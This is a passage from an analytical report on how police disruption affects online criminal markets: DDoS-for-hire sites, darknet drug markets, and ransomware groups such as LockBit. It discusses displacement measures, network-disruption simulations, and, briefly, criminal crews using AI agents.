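Collier and colleagues found a longer effect from an action that did not involve seizing booters' servers or domains. In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its section for booters and banned their advertisements after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks. Buyers had used the section to find and compare sellers, so closing it affected many booters at once. Other events that autumn, including the arrest of two prominent operators, may have contributed to the fall.

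By contrast, the seizure of Webstresser, the biggest booter of its time, in April 2018 preceded a 21% fall in attacks that lasted three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, which Collier and colleagues think was revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation. For all these estimates, the researchers first looked for significant dips in the data and then matched them to known events, so some of the matches could be coincidences.

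### Warning would-be buyers

From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA ran Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising throughout 2017 but levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. Collier and colleagues used the United States for comparison because the two countries' booter customers share a language and many online communities. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the advertisements ended.

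The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. Collier and colleagues think it kept new customers out by correcting a common belief that booting was more or less legal. But a British court sentenced a man over another booter in the month the campaign began, and the Webstresser seizure came before the campaign ended. Data from one campaign in one country isn't enough to fully separate the effects of the campaign, the sentencing and the seizure.

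Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested seven later campaigns with a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in places that received the advertisements with that in places that did not. The campaigns ran in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Portugal, according to ONE Conference's *The effect of online ad campaigns on cybercrime*. Vu and colleagues describe the results as mixed and short-term, so the British result may be better than police should normally expect.

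### Seizures since 2024

Police have since combined seizures with warnings more often. In December 2024 they seized 27 booters and arrested three administrators in France and Germany, the National Crime Agency reported. In April 2026 police from 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, says seized data helped identify millions of user accounts.

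The American part of the April action also went beyond domain names. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* describes both searches of the servers behind booter websites and search-engine advertisements aimed at buyers in the United States and elsewhere. Taking those servers could set an operator back more than taking a domain, because he would need a backup of his customer records and software to recover.

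In September 2026 the Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which had already lost a domain in 2022. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that security researchers had estimated its user base at more than 550,000 and that court documents tied it to hundreds of attacks since 2022. *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) puts the number of attacks in the hundreds of thousands. Either way, losing a domain had not shut the service down permanently.

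Police have published the numbers of domains, arrests and warnings for these later actions, but those figures don't measure whether attacks fell. The 75,000 warnings would be especially worth evaluating because they reached people who already had accounts, while the British advertisements seem to have worked mainly on people who had not yet started.

### How far the results apply to serious crime

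Most attack-for-hire sites, or booters, earn little, and many of their operators began as customers, yet they could put a site back online within hours of a seizure. A better-funded group could probably replace a domain at least as fast. Replacing other assets can take much longer, as Emotet's operators found when they lost control of the computers they had infected. Booters that bounced their attacks off other people's servers had no network of infected computers to rebuild.

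The loss of customers is harder to generalize to ransomware. A teenager who wants to win a game may give up when a website disappears, but a ransomware affiliate has far more money at stake and may already know the group's staff through private channels, so a new address is a small obstacle. He might still leave if he thought police had his records, as Hive's affiliates apparently did. Collier and colleagues, in the slides for their booter study, call it "unusual" that interventions work in the booter market.

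Politically motivated attackers are a useful comparison because they use the same kind of attack. NoName057(16), the pro-Russian network that recovered quickly from police action in July 2025, had mobilised about 4,000 supporters to install its attack software, according to Eurojust. These volunteers had joined through a messaging service. CSIS's *What the Recent DDoSIA Campaigns in Denmark Tell Us* describes further repeated attacks on Denmark and Greenland linked to the network. Legal warnings and a change of web address are unlikely to deter people who join for a cause and receive their instructions directly.

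Some criminal operations have no outside customers. A small crew that used AI agents to break into companies and kept the proceeds could restore its software without winning back thousands of buyers. The loss of traffic that hurt the returning booters would not slow it down.

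## When a criminal market is closed, does the trade stop or move?

Closing a market achieves less if its buyers and sellers carry on somewhere else. When seized booter sites reopened at new addresses, most of their customers did not follow, but attacks recovered within weeks because other sites were selling them. Criminologists have studied the same problem for decades in burglary, street violence and drug dealing, and have a standard way to measure it.

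### How criminologists measure displacement

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a measure they developed called the weighted displacement quotient. It compares crime in three areas. Police act in the target area. The surrounding area is where crime would most likely go if it moved. The control area resembles the target but is out of reach of the police action, so it gives an idea of what would have happened anyway. With the letters changed, the formula in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* is:

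WDQ = (S₂/C₂ − S₁/C₁) ÷ (T₂/C₂ − T₁/C₁)

T, S and C are the numbers of crimes in the target, surrounding and control areas. Subscript 1 means before the police action and 2 means after it. The left-hand bracket is the change in the surrounding area relative to the control area, and the right-hand bracket is the same measure for the target area.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* applies the formula to a project in Lancashire, England. Police there tried to reduce crime in a poor neighbourhood of mostly rented homes, using stricter enforcement, better lighting and fencing, and work with young people.

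| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected if it had followed the control area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 207 | 110 | 214 | −104 |
| Surrounding | 178 | 157 | 184 | −27 |
| Control | 308 | 318 | – | – |

The quotient is −0.084 ÷ −0.326, or about 0.26. The guide prints 0.411, but its own counts give 0.26, as does dividing the two differences in the last column. For every 100 crimes the project prevented in the target area, it seems to have prevented another 26 nearby.

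When crime has fallen in the target area, a positive quotient means that the benefits spread to the surrounding area, and a negative one means that crime moved there. If the surrounding area had had 52 more crimes than expected, the quotient would have been −0.5, meaning that displacement had offset half of the reduction. A quotient below −1 means that crime rose more nearby than it fell in the target area.

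The quotient doesn't show whether a result could be due to chance, and it varies widely when the counts are small. Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, propose adding up the changes instead of dividing them, which lets them calculate a margin of error. Their method needs a second control area, so they made up figures for one when they applied the method to the Lancashire counts. Even with several hundred crimes in the data, their estimated reduction of 118 crimes had a wide 95% interval, from 40 to 196.

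### What happened after police action on the street

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder or less rewarding in particular places, and concluded that crime usually did not move elsewhere as a result. They found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations where it could have shown up, and the opposite, a spread of benefits, in 27%. In the 13 studies where they could estimate the overall result, if crime had moved, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction in the targeted place.

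"Hot spots" policing concentrates officers on a few high-crime streets or addresses. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) collected 78 tests of this approach from 65 studies. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests, and the benefits were more likely to spread to nearby streets than crime was to move there.

An experiment in Bogotá had a worse outcome. For eight months the city sent more police patrols, more municipal services such as street-light repairs, or both to some of 1,919 street segments. According to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*, any crime the extra patrols deterred was more than offset by a rise, mainly in property crime, on other streets within 250 metres.

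Most studies of displacement look only for crime moving to nearby streets and rarely check whether offenders waited for the police to leave. Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable*, tested for both using 3,423 surprise roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil. Violent crime fell by 35% around an average roadblock. It rose by 6% immediately after officers left, then fell again over the next two or three days, which cancelled out the rise. They found no displacement to blocks up to 1.5 kilometres away.

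Street crime often stays put partly because offenders prefer places they know. A burglar who moves to a new district has to learn which houses are empty and who might notice him. Drug dealing may be more mobile, because dealers and regular customers can arrange to meet somewhere else. Carvalho and Guerra cite a 1990 review of 18 police crackdowns, which found displacement in four studies of drug trafficking. A large crackdown in Vancouver pushed drug use into neighbouring parts of the city without affecting prices, but a controlled experiment elsewhere found no such shift.

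### Silk Road and Operation Onymous

Someone who sells drugs online can move even more easily, because he can keep his stock, supplier and packaging and register on another website. Since 2011, much of this trade has taken place on darknet markets, where people connect through the anonymity network Tor and pay in cryptocurrency. The market's operator gives sellers a place to list drugs, publishes buyers' reviews and holds each payment in escrow until the goods arrive, but he doesn't usually sell drugs himself.

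US authorities closed Silk Road, the first successful darknet market, in October 2013, arresting its founder and seizing the money in escrow. The FBI estimated its total sales at about $200 million. By early November, former administrators and sellers, with undercover police among them, had opened Silk Road 2.0. Dealers also joined two existing markets, and in six weeks their number doubled on Black Market Reloaded and more than quadrupled on Sheep.

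Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, concluded that the trade as a whole recovers from market closures in the long run. They copied the pages of 35 markets a total of 1,908 times and analysed 16 of the markets in detail. They estimated sales from buyers' reviews, which many markets required after each purchase. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, they estimated total sales at $300,000 to $500,000 a day.

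Sellers were used to moving between markets. By mid-2015 police had seized seven of the 35 markets on Soska and Christin's list, and the operators of another 14 appeared to have run off with their customers' money. Relying on one market was therefore risky even if the police did nothing, and many sellers kept accounts on several.

In November 2014, police from 17 countries closed Silk Road 2.0 and other markets in Operation Onymous. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) compared five markets in the months before and after the operation and found that its effect lasted less than two months. Many dealers retired, but prices did not rise.

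One theory treats enforcement as a kind of tax. Dealers want to be paid for the risk of prison, so when the risk goes up, they should charge more and some buyers should buy less. Prices did not rise after Onymous, so either the remaining dealers did not feel much more at risk, or enough others were willing to sell at the old price.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what happened to sales. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni read Soska and Christin's data as showing that sales fell significantly after Onymous, and that the surviving markets, Agora and Evolution, were growing again after a few weeks. Van Wegberg and Verburgh cite the same data as evidence that trade grew after both Silk Road closures. Both can be true if sales dipped and later passed their old level.

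Fraud by a market's own operators may have done more damage than the police. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* counted sellers' names in almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets. The number dropped by 627 after the police operation Onymous and by 910 after Evolution's operators disappeared in March 2015 with the money held in escrow. Evolution was the largest market at the time, which may explain much of the difference. Some sellers whose names disappeared may also have kept trading under other names.

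Publicity about police work may even have helped the markets. In *We know where you are, what you are doing*, Ladegaard analysed ten months of daily trade data from two markets and found that trade increased after heavier media coverage of policing. Potential customers learn from news reports that the markets exist and that other people use them. The British advertisements against booters may have worked by telling buyers that they were breaking the law, which drug buyers presumably already know. But Ladegaard studied only two markets and had no comparison group, so something else could have increased both the coverage and the sales.

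### The operation against AlphaBay and Hansa

In 2017, American and Dutch police tried to exploit displacement. A tip about a server's location had led the Dutch police to Hansa, a fairly small darknet market. After a year-long investigation, German police arrested its administrators, and the Dutch copied the market onto servers they controlled and ran it for 27 days. They switched off the encryption of private messages, which let them read buyers' street addresses.

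While they were doing this, in early July, the FBI took down AlphaBay, a far larger market. US officials said it had more than 40,000 sellers and 200,000 buyers. The FBI didn't announce the takedown, so users couldn't tell whether police had raided AlphaBay or its operators had stolen their money. Many users moved to Hansa, which the Dutch police controlled. On 20 July the police closed Hansa and made the operation public. The two actions were called Operation Bayonet.

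Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream*, studied Dream Market, which became the largest market after the closures. They had been copying its forum since 2014. About 20 people a day registered there before July 2017, and more than 60 a day afterwards, with 180 on some days. Dream Market's user base grew from about 10,000 to almost 20,000 in nine months.

They then examined all 220 sellers who registered between 1 July and 1 September. Many sellers on these markets publish a PGP key, a code that lets customers send them encrypted messages. Only the key's owner can read those messages, so the key also serves as proof of identity. Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked up each seller in Grams, a search engine that linked accounts on different markets if they shared a username or key.

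| Where the 220 new Dream Market sellers had sold before | Share |
|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| AlphaBay and Hansa | 8% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| No traceable history | 40% |

(The text of the paper gives AlphaBay's share as 40%, but its count of 131 sellers with a known past fits the figures above.)

Of those 131 sellers, 66% kept both their username and their key. Another 20% changed only the key, 8% changed only the username, and 6% changed both but left some other clue, such as an old email address. After Hansa closed, sellers with a record there almost stopped arriving, while the number with no traceable history kept growing. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of these "new" sellers were old ones who had abandoned their identities because they feared the police knew who they were. They call this the first sign of a "game-changing police intervention".

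That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Hansa was small, so few of its sellers would have appeared on Dream Market even after an ordinary takedown. The study also doesn't report what share of the sellers who joined Dream Market before July 2017 had no history. If that share was usually around 40%, nothing unusual happened. The operation put drug markets in the news, which may have attracted real beginners, as Ladegaard's result would suggest.

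The number of sellers who took precautions is uncertain too. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, an earlier factsheet by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, reported that 46% of 117 sellers with a known past (about 54) had changed their name, key or both. In the later paper the figure was 34% of 131 (about 45), so the researchers must have reclassified some sellers. Nobody can repeat the analysis in the same way, because Grams shut down in December 2017.

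Most of AlphaBay's sellers do not appear in the study, whose 220 newcomers are a tiny fraction of the 40,000 sellers that officials counted. Some sellers may have quit, but others probably already had a Dream Market account, went to a different market or never joined the forum. In November 2017, the University of Sydney's *A distributed resilience among darknet markets* described demand as apparently unchanged, although the remaining markets were facing closures, extortion attempts and long-running attacks on their websites.

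Taking over Hansa also gave police information they could use against its dealers and buyers. The Next Web reports that they arrested about a dozen of its top dealers soon after the takeover and seized millions of dollars in bitcoin. A few months later, Dutch officers visited 37 buyers at home. They took one, who had ordered 150 ecstasy pills, into custody and let the rest off with a warning.

### Opioids in 2019 and closures since 2025

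Market closures can make particular drugs harder to get, at least for a while. *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, tracked opioid listings on 12 large markets throughout 2019. When a market closed, opioids, especially fentanyl, became scarcer and more expensive. Police seizures had more effect than other closures. Some sellers moved to other markets, and some changed which drugs they sold. Most of these effects were short-lived.

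After Onymous, by contrast, drug prices in general did not rise. Fentanyl may have had fewer sellers than cannabis or ecstasy, so losing some mattered more. Because fentanyl can kill in very small doses, a brief shortage could save lives even if the number of sellers recovered within a few months.

Archetyp had over half a million active users and more than 17,000 listings when police closed it in June 2025, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. The market that opened a month later had more than twice as many listings, but this doesn't show that trade more than doubled, because the new market could also draw on sellers from the two markets that shut down after Archetyp. A seller can also copy his listings to a new site in minutes, whether or not anyone buys from him there.

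Police also targeted sellers directly in 2025. TRM Labs' *Operation RapTor* reports 270 arrests and the seizure of two metric tons of drugs and more than $200 million in cash and cryptocurrency. An arrested dealer can't register on another market the next day, but these totals don't show what happened to sales.

### Why displacement is hard to measure online

The Lancashire calculation depends on a control area that the police action did not affect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* states that there should be no possibility of the action affecting the control area. An evaluator of a neighbourhood operation can choose a similar neighbourhood across town, but online drug markets are all equally close to one another, and a seller can reach any of them with a new account. The markets most like the closed one would make the best controls, but they are also where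 its sellers are most likely to go.

Using a market that absorbed displaced trade as a control can make a takedown look much better than it was. Suppose two markets each handle 100 sales a day. Police close the first, and half of its trade moves to the second while the other half stops. Total sales fall from 200 to 150, a real reduction of 50. An evaluator who used the second market as a control would see its sales rise by 50% and assume that the closed market would have grown by the same amount. He would credit the police with preventing 150 sales a day, three times the true number.

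Adding up sales on all known markets avoids this error, and Soska and Christin did something close to it. But the trade was growing fast, so it is hard to know what total sales would have been without the takedown. Counting only the surviving markets is worse because, as Décary-Hétu and Giommoni point out, those markets can grow while total trade shrinks, so their growth alone doesn't prove displacement.

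Following individual sellers, as van Wegberg and Verburgh did, works only while the sellers can be recognised. The more an operation frightens sellers, the more of them will change their names and keys, and one who does this thoroughly looks the same in the data as one who has retired. Dealers may also leave public markets for private messages with customers they know. Researchers can't see that trade, so it would look as if it had stopped. Street dealers have been seen to make a similar change after crackdowns, from selling in the open to taking orders by phone.

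### What a seller loses with his name

A buyer on a darknet market can't inspect the drugs before paying, and he can't go to court if they are fake. Escrow protects him if the parcel never comes, but he still can't know whether the drugs will be any good, so he relies on reviews from earlier customers. A new seller can't quickly build up the hundreds of good reviews that an established one has, because each review normally requires a completed sale. He has to find buyers willing to take a chance on him, perhaps by charging less.

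Van Wegberg and Verburgh compare a seller who starts again under a new name to a Michelin-starred restaurant that moves to another city and changes its name, website and phone number. They did not measure how many sales a seller loses this way. But about 86 of the 131 sellers they traced kept both name and key within weeks of a major police operation, which suggests that they valued their reputations more than the extra safety of a new identity. The loss also varies a great deal between sellers. Soska and Christin found that the vast majority took in less than $10,000 over the whole study period, so many had little reputation to lose.

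Shutting a market destroys the reviews stored there, but a seller can carry much of his reputation elsewhere. If he has a backup of his key, which is a small file, he can prove to old customers on any other market that he is the same person. New customers could look up his record on Grams while it existed. Software could restore his shop just as easily, with the same listings and key. Infiltration, by contrast, makes the seller's name dangerous to use even if he still has his key, because the police may know whose it is.

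Customer reviews don't matter to a crew that has no customers, such as one that uses AI agents to steal or extort money from companies. It has to convince victims that paying will get their files back, but ransomware groups have changed their names and carried on, so an unfamiliar name evidently doesn't prevent that. Such a crew can drop its identity after every disruption and lose almost nothing, whereas a successful drug seller would lose years of work.

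The crew may still buy stolen passwords or access to company networks, though, and police who secretly run the market where it shops can watch what it orders and how it pays. They would probably learn less than they did on Hansa, because a buyer of passwords doesn't have to give a delivery address.

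## Do arrests, exposure and distrust achieve more than seizing machines?

Most large ransomware groups depend on affiliates, so they can't drop their identity as easily as a crew without customers can. An affiliate trusts the group to pay his share and to keep the records of his crimes away from the police. In 2024 police seized the servers of LockBit, then the largest ransomware group, and also set out to destroy its affiliates' trust.

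### LockBit

LockBit was responsible for 25% of ransomware attacks in the year before police acted, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*. It had claimed over 2,000 victims and received more than $120 million in ransoms, according to US Justice Department figures quoted in Hogan Lovells' *National Crime Agency disrupts LockBit’s enterprise*.

On 20 February 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) announced that it had infiltrated LockBit's network and taken over its leak site and the system that affiliates used to build and carry out attacks. The NCA's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* reports that investigators also obtained LockBit's source code and more than 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files. Police took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates and froze over 200 cryptocurrency accounts.

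The NCA then used the leak site to publish, day by day, what it had learned about the group. LockBit still held data stolen from companies that had paid a ransom, although it had promised to delete the data. Its decryption tools sometimes failed. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit's administrator, known as LockBitSupp, had apologised and said he had expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed, built another 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

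LockBit soon opened a new leak site, but padded it with old victims and attacks that used other groups' ransomware. On 7 May 2024, Britain, the United States and Australia identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national, and sanctioned him. Khoroshev had once offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. The US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

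By then, monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% and the number of active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. The fall in affiliates is less impressive than it looks, because the 194 were all those the NCA had identified up to February, while the 69 were those active in the few months afterwards. Up to 114 of the 194 had never received a ransom, so LockBit could have lost more than half of its affiliates without losing any income. The NCA's judgement that the remaining attackers were less sophisticated and did less damage is stronger evidence, although the agency was assessing its own operation.

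| Period | LockBit's position |
|---|---|
| Year to February 2024 | 25% of ransomware attacks |
| 2025 | 35th in Cisco Talos' ranking, down from first in 2024 |
| October to December 2025 | 79 victims listed |
| January to March 2026 | 163 victims listed, fourth place |
| July to September 2026 | Outside the top ten |

The 2025 ranking comes from Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025*, and the later positions come from the security firm Check Point. LockBit released version 5.0 of its ransomware in September 2025 and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. Check Point found at least a dozen victims that month. But Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers* notes that half the attacks used version 3.0, which outsiders have been able to use since its builder leaked in 2022.

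LockBit's recovery peaked early in 2026. Even then, its 163 victims were only about 8% of all those listed, and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) says some may have been recycled or invented. Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026) reports that LockBit listed fewer victims in each quarter of the year. RansomLook's *Lockbit5* page, which tracks the group's leak site, showed just 18 new posts in the 30 days to 22 August.

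Police seized LockBit's machines and exposed its people in the same operation, so we can't tell from this case which did more. But a shortage of servers doesn't explain why LockBit was still much smaller two years after it had a working site again. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* reports that its rivals RansomHub and then Qilin had tried to take over its affiliates. Researchers cited in Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) suggest that those who moved had found new partners and didn't want to return. In May 2025, hackers gave them another reason to stay away by leaking LockBit's affiliate accounts, wallet addresses and negotiations (ITPro, *LockBit ransomware group falls victim to hackers itself*).

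### Ransom payments and victim numbers since 2023

LockBit's decline did not reduce the number of companies that ransomware groups claim to have attacked. Total ransom payments did fall after 2023, by nearly 30% in one year.

| Year | Ransom payments traced | Share of victims paying | Victims listed, January to March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $1.25 billion | 72.2% | – |
| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8% | 977 |
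| 2025 | $820 million so far | 28.8% | 2,285 |
| 2026 | Not yet available | – | 2,122 |

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated the payment totals, and the 2023 figure comes from one of its earlier reports. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the shares of victims who paid, which also come from Chainalysis. The victim counts are from Check Point.

The small fall in ransomware payments in 2025 may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more of them. According to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, the company first estimated 2024 payments at $813 million and later raised the figure for the same reason. It expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million.

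However, far fewer victims seem to be paying. Claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025, while the share paying fell from 63.8% to 28.8%. If those figures are comparable, the number who paid fell by about a third (1.5 × 28.8 ÷ 63.8 = 0.68). Revenue held up because the remaining payments were larger. Chainalysis found that the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556. But Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), which surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations that had been hit, found that the median payment had dropped. The trend evidently depends on which victims researchers count.

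Leak sites listed 2,830 victims between July and September 2026, the most Check Point has recorded in any quarter. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted fewer victims, 2,627, but that this was also a record. Check Point counted 117 active ransomware brands, 42 of which had never listed a victim before.

Several things could explain why fewer victims pay. Chainalysis partly credits police action against ransomware groups, their infrastructure and their money launderers, along with better incident response and closer scrutiny by regulators. Arete, a firm that helps companies recover from attacks, told Chainalysis that victims had better backups and software for stopping intruders early. A company that can restore its own files has less need to pay, whatever the police have done. Some victims may also refuse on principle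 or because they don't trust the criminals. Several well-known organisations rejected large demands in the third quarter of 2026.

The market's split into smaller groups could have the same effect. A group that expects to last only a few months has little reason to build the reputation that established groups want for unlocking files after payment. A bug in the ransomware of one small group, Obscura, made files over one gigabyte impossible to recover, even for victims who paid. Some groups also repost old victims, which makes the share of victims who pay look lower than it is.

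Better preparation by victims best fits the long decline in the share of ransomware victims who pay, although it doesn't explain why the drop in 2025 was so steep. Fragmentation among ransomware groups probably isn't the main cause. The ten largest groups increased their share of victims from 57% in the third quarter of 2025 to 71% in the first quarter of 2026, yet Check Point still described payment rates as historically low. *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (Check Point, 2026) put the rate at about 23%. Enforcement against LockBit can't be the whole explanation either, because the share paying was already falling between 2022 and 2023.

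### Simulating the removal of criminals

Police often try to arrest the leader of a network, hoping the rest will collapse. Bloemink (2024) reports that about a decade before LockBit's takedown, Dutch police asked Peter Sloot, a professor of complex systems, to model illegal cannabis growing and find out how to unbalance it permanently. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot published a simulation of such a network in 2014, and Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarises it.

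Researchers combined police intelligence from January 2008 to January 2012, including informants' reports, with arrest records from the same region. They used these to reconstruct a network of people involved in several criminal markets, kept only those connected with cannabis, and mapped the jobs involved in growing it. Some jobs had many people who could do them, but coordinators, owners of shops selling growing equipment, and specialists such as those who tampered with the electricity supply were harder to replace.

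The researchers simulated five ways of removing people from the network. Two targeted the best-connected or most influential members, two targeted people with valuable skills or roles, and one removed people at random. After each removal, the remaining members formed new connections to try to repair the network. Nobody knew exactly how criminals choose replacements, so the researchers tried three possible rules.

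None of the five strategies disrupted the network effectively, and in some cases it became more efficient. Such networks often grow through chance acquaintance, so messages and goods may pass through more people than necessary. Losing a member forces the others to reorganise.

A small made-up network shows how this can happen. A common measure of efficiency is

E = average of 1/d over all pairs of members

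where d is the number of links separating a pair. Suppose Anna knows Bart, Bart knows Chris, and Chris knows Dirk. Three pairs are one link apart, two pairs are two links apart, and Anna and Dirk are three apart. E is therefore (3 + 2 × ½ + ⅓) ÷ 6, or about 0.72. If police arrest Chris and Dirk starts dealing directly with Bart, E rises to (2 + ½) ÷ 3, or about 0.83. This works only if Chris was just a go-between. If he was the only one who could wire up the plantation, the better-connected network couldn't grow anything until it found another electrician.

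Duijn and colleagues still saw a use for arrests. They found that newly formed networks were easier to disrupt than older ones, and argued that repeated action would gradually force a network into the open, giving police a chance to identify the replacements.

van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, are less optimistic on that last point. Their model, based on Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023, lets simulated criminals change both their connections and whether they commit crimes, according to the risks and rewards. Arresting people who linked otherwise separate parts of the network reduced crime at first, but the effect did not last. Some interventions increased crime while leaving fewer connections for police to see. Whether pressure exposes a network or hides it therefore depends partly on how a researcher assumes its members will react.

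Careful targeting worked well in other simulations. In *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017), removing the people who connected others broke up the network in the fewest steps of any strategy tested. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulated police action using data on 16,847 drug deals between 7,295 users of a darknet market. Removing key members worked when police could remove many of them. When police could reach only a small part of the market, they deterred more trade by spreading misleading signals or removing large numbers of poorly connected users.

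LockBit was closer to that result. Police could not arrest most affiliates, but they could make them all nervous. A ransomware group can replace people more easily than a cannabis grower who needs a local electrician, because it can recruit online from almost anywhere. But it has to find people who will trust it, and a police notice on its own website makes that harder.

### Suspects beyond the reach of arrest

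Russia does not extradite its own citizens. When police moved against LockBit in February 2024, they arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine, and two other defendants were already in custody awaiting trial in the United States. Two Russian nationals were indicted but not arrested. Khoroshev also remained free, and LockBit released its new version 16 months after police named him.

Naming a suspect can still limit where he travels, whom he can trust and where he keeps his money. The ransomware group Devman may be an example. In January 2026 Interpol added its alleged operator, Oleg Nefedov, to its wanted list. All three of Devman's leak sites were offline by early February, and its victims fell from 82 in the last quarter of 2025 to 25 in the first quarter of 2026. He may have moved to another brand, though, since he had already worked with Conti and Black Basta.

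Exposure may also change where a group attacks. The United States accounted for over half of LockBit's victims before the takedown but only about 21% in early 2026, while LockBit accounted for 37% of all listed victims in Mexico and 31% in Brazil. Check Point suspects the group was avoiding the countries that pursue ransomware groups most aggressively, but LockBit may instead have attracted affiliates who work in other regions.

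Arrest is a more realistic threat where governments cooperate. In November 2026, Ukrainian police and the FBI arrested four members of a gang that had extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies, according to *Ukraine arrests key members of ransomware gang that extorted $40.5 million* (Markovic, 2026). Spanish and German police had recently arrested three people over the KillSec ransomware operation, including a 16-year-old they suspect of being an operator.

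### A smaller group with more software

The Gentlemen, a ransomware group that began listing victims in September 2025, shows how few people a large operation now needs at its centre. Its founder had left Qilin after a quarrel over about $48,000 in unpaid commission. In May 2026 someone leaked the group's internal database, which contained nine accounts. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) reports that one administrator wrote the ransomware, ran the servers and managed payouts. Check Point also reports that he built the affiliates' control panel in three days with an AI coding assistant.

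The leak did not hurt The Gentlemen the way exposure had hurt LockBit. The group listed 166 victims in the first quarter of 2026 and 339 in the third, when it ranked second. Police had not announced that they controlled its systems, so affiliates may have seen the leak as an embarrassment rather than a threat of arrest. The group also started with about 14,700 network devices that it had already broken into, which gave affiliates a strong reason to join.

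Software weakens the effect of arresting people with scarce skills. If an AI coding assistant can build a control panel in three days, losing the programmer who used to maintain it matters less. In a model like Duijn's, arresting a skilled worker leaves no gap if software can do the job. The others don't have to ask around for a replacement, so police lose a chance to notice them. Coding assistance reduced the number of programmers The Gentlemen's administrator needed, but he still relied on affiliates to carry out attacks and on his experience of working with Embargo, LockBit, Medusa and Qilin.

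Distrust does less damage to a group with fewer people in it. A crew that used AI agents in place of affiliates would have nobody to argue with over commission, and police would have no affiliates to frighten with a message. An infiltration as thorough as the one at Hansa would reveal fewer accomplices. The crew would still have to trust anyone who sold it access or laundered its money, and those people could inform on it. Its records could also reveal more, because an AI agent can log every step of an attack, whereas human accomplices may avoid writing things down.

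The threat of prison still deters the people who remain involved, but it can't deter the AI agents. Europol expects criminals increasingly to commit crimes without being directly involved in them. Someone who only starts a program may feel safer than someone who spends weeks inside a victim's network. They may also find the risk more attractive because they may keep the whole ransom, instead of giving up the 15% to 20% that the ransomware group Qilin takes.

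Having fewer people makes a mistake or betrayal less likely, but it leaves the group with fewer substitutes. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance in a year of being caught or giving the group away. The chance that this happens to at least one of n members is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5% chance of being arrested, the chance of at least one arrest is about 37% for a group of nine and 5% for a lone operator. However, the group might carry on after losing a member, while a lone operator's arrest would stop everything that required him. In practice, the chances within a group aren't independent, since one arrested member can lead police to the rest, a risk a lone operator doesn't face.

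Arresting the operator might not end the operation if somebody else had a copy of the software. People with no connection to LockBit already use LockBit 3.0, and an associate with a full backup could inherit much more than that. The associate would still need the passwords and the keys to the cryptocurrency wallets. If only the operator had those, his arrest would remove access that nobody could restore from the backup.

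That advantage depends on whether police can catch him. In February 2024 police arrested LockBit suspects in Poland and Ukraine, but the group's administrator stayed free. If AI agents take over the affiliates' work, a group may no longer need members in countries where police can arrest them, and may be left with only an administrator they can't reach.

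## How much criminal work do AI agents do now?

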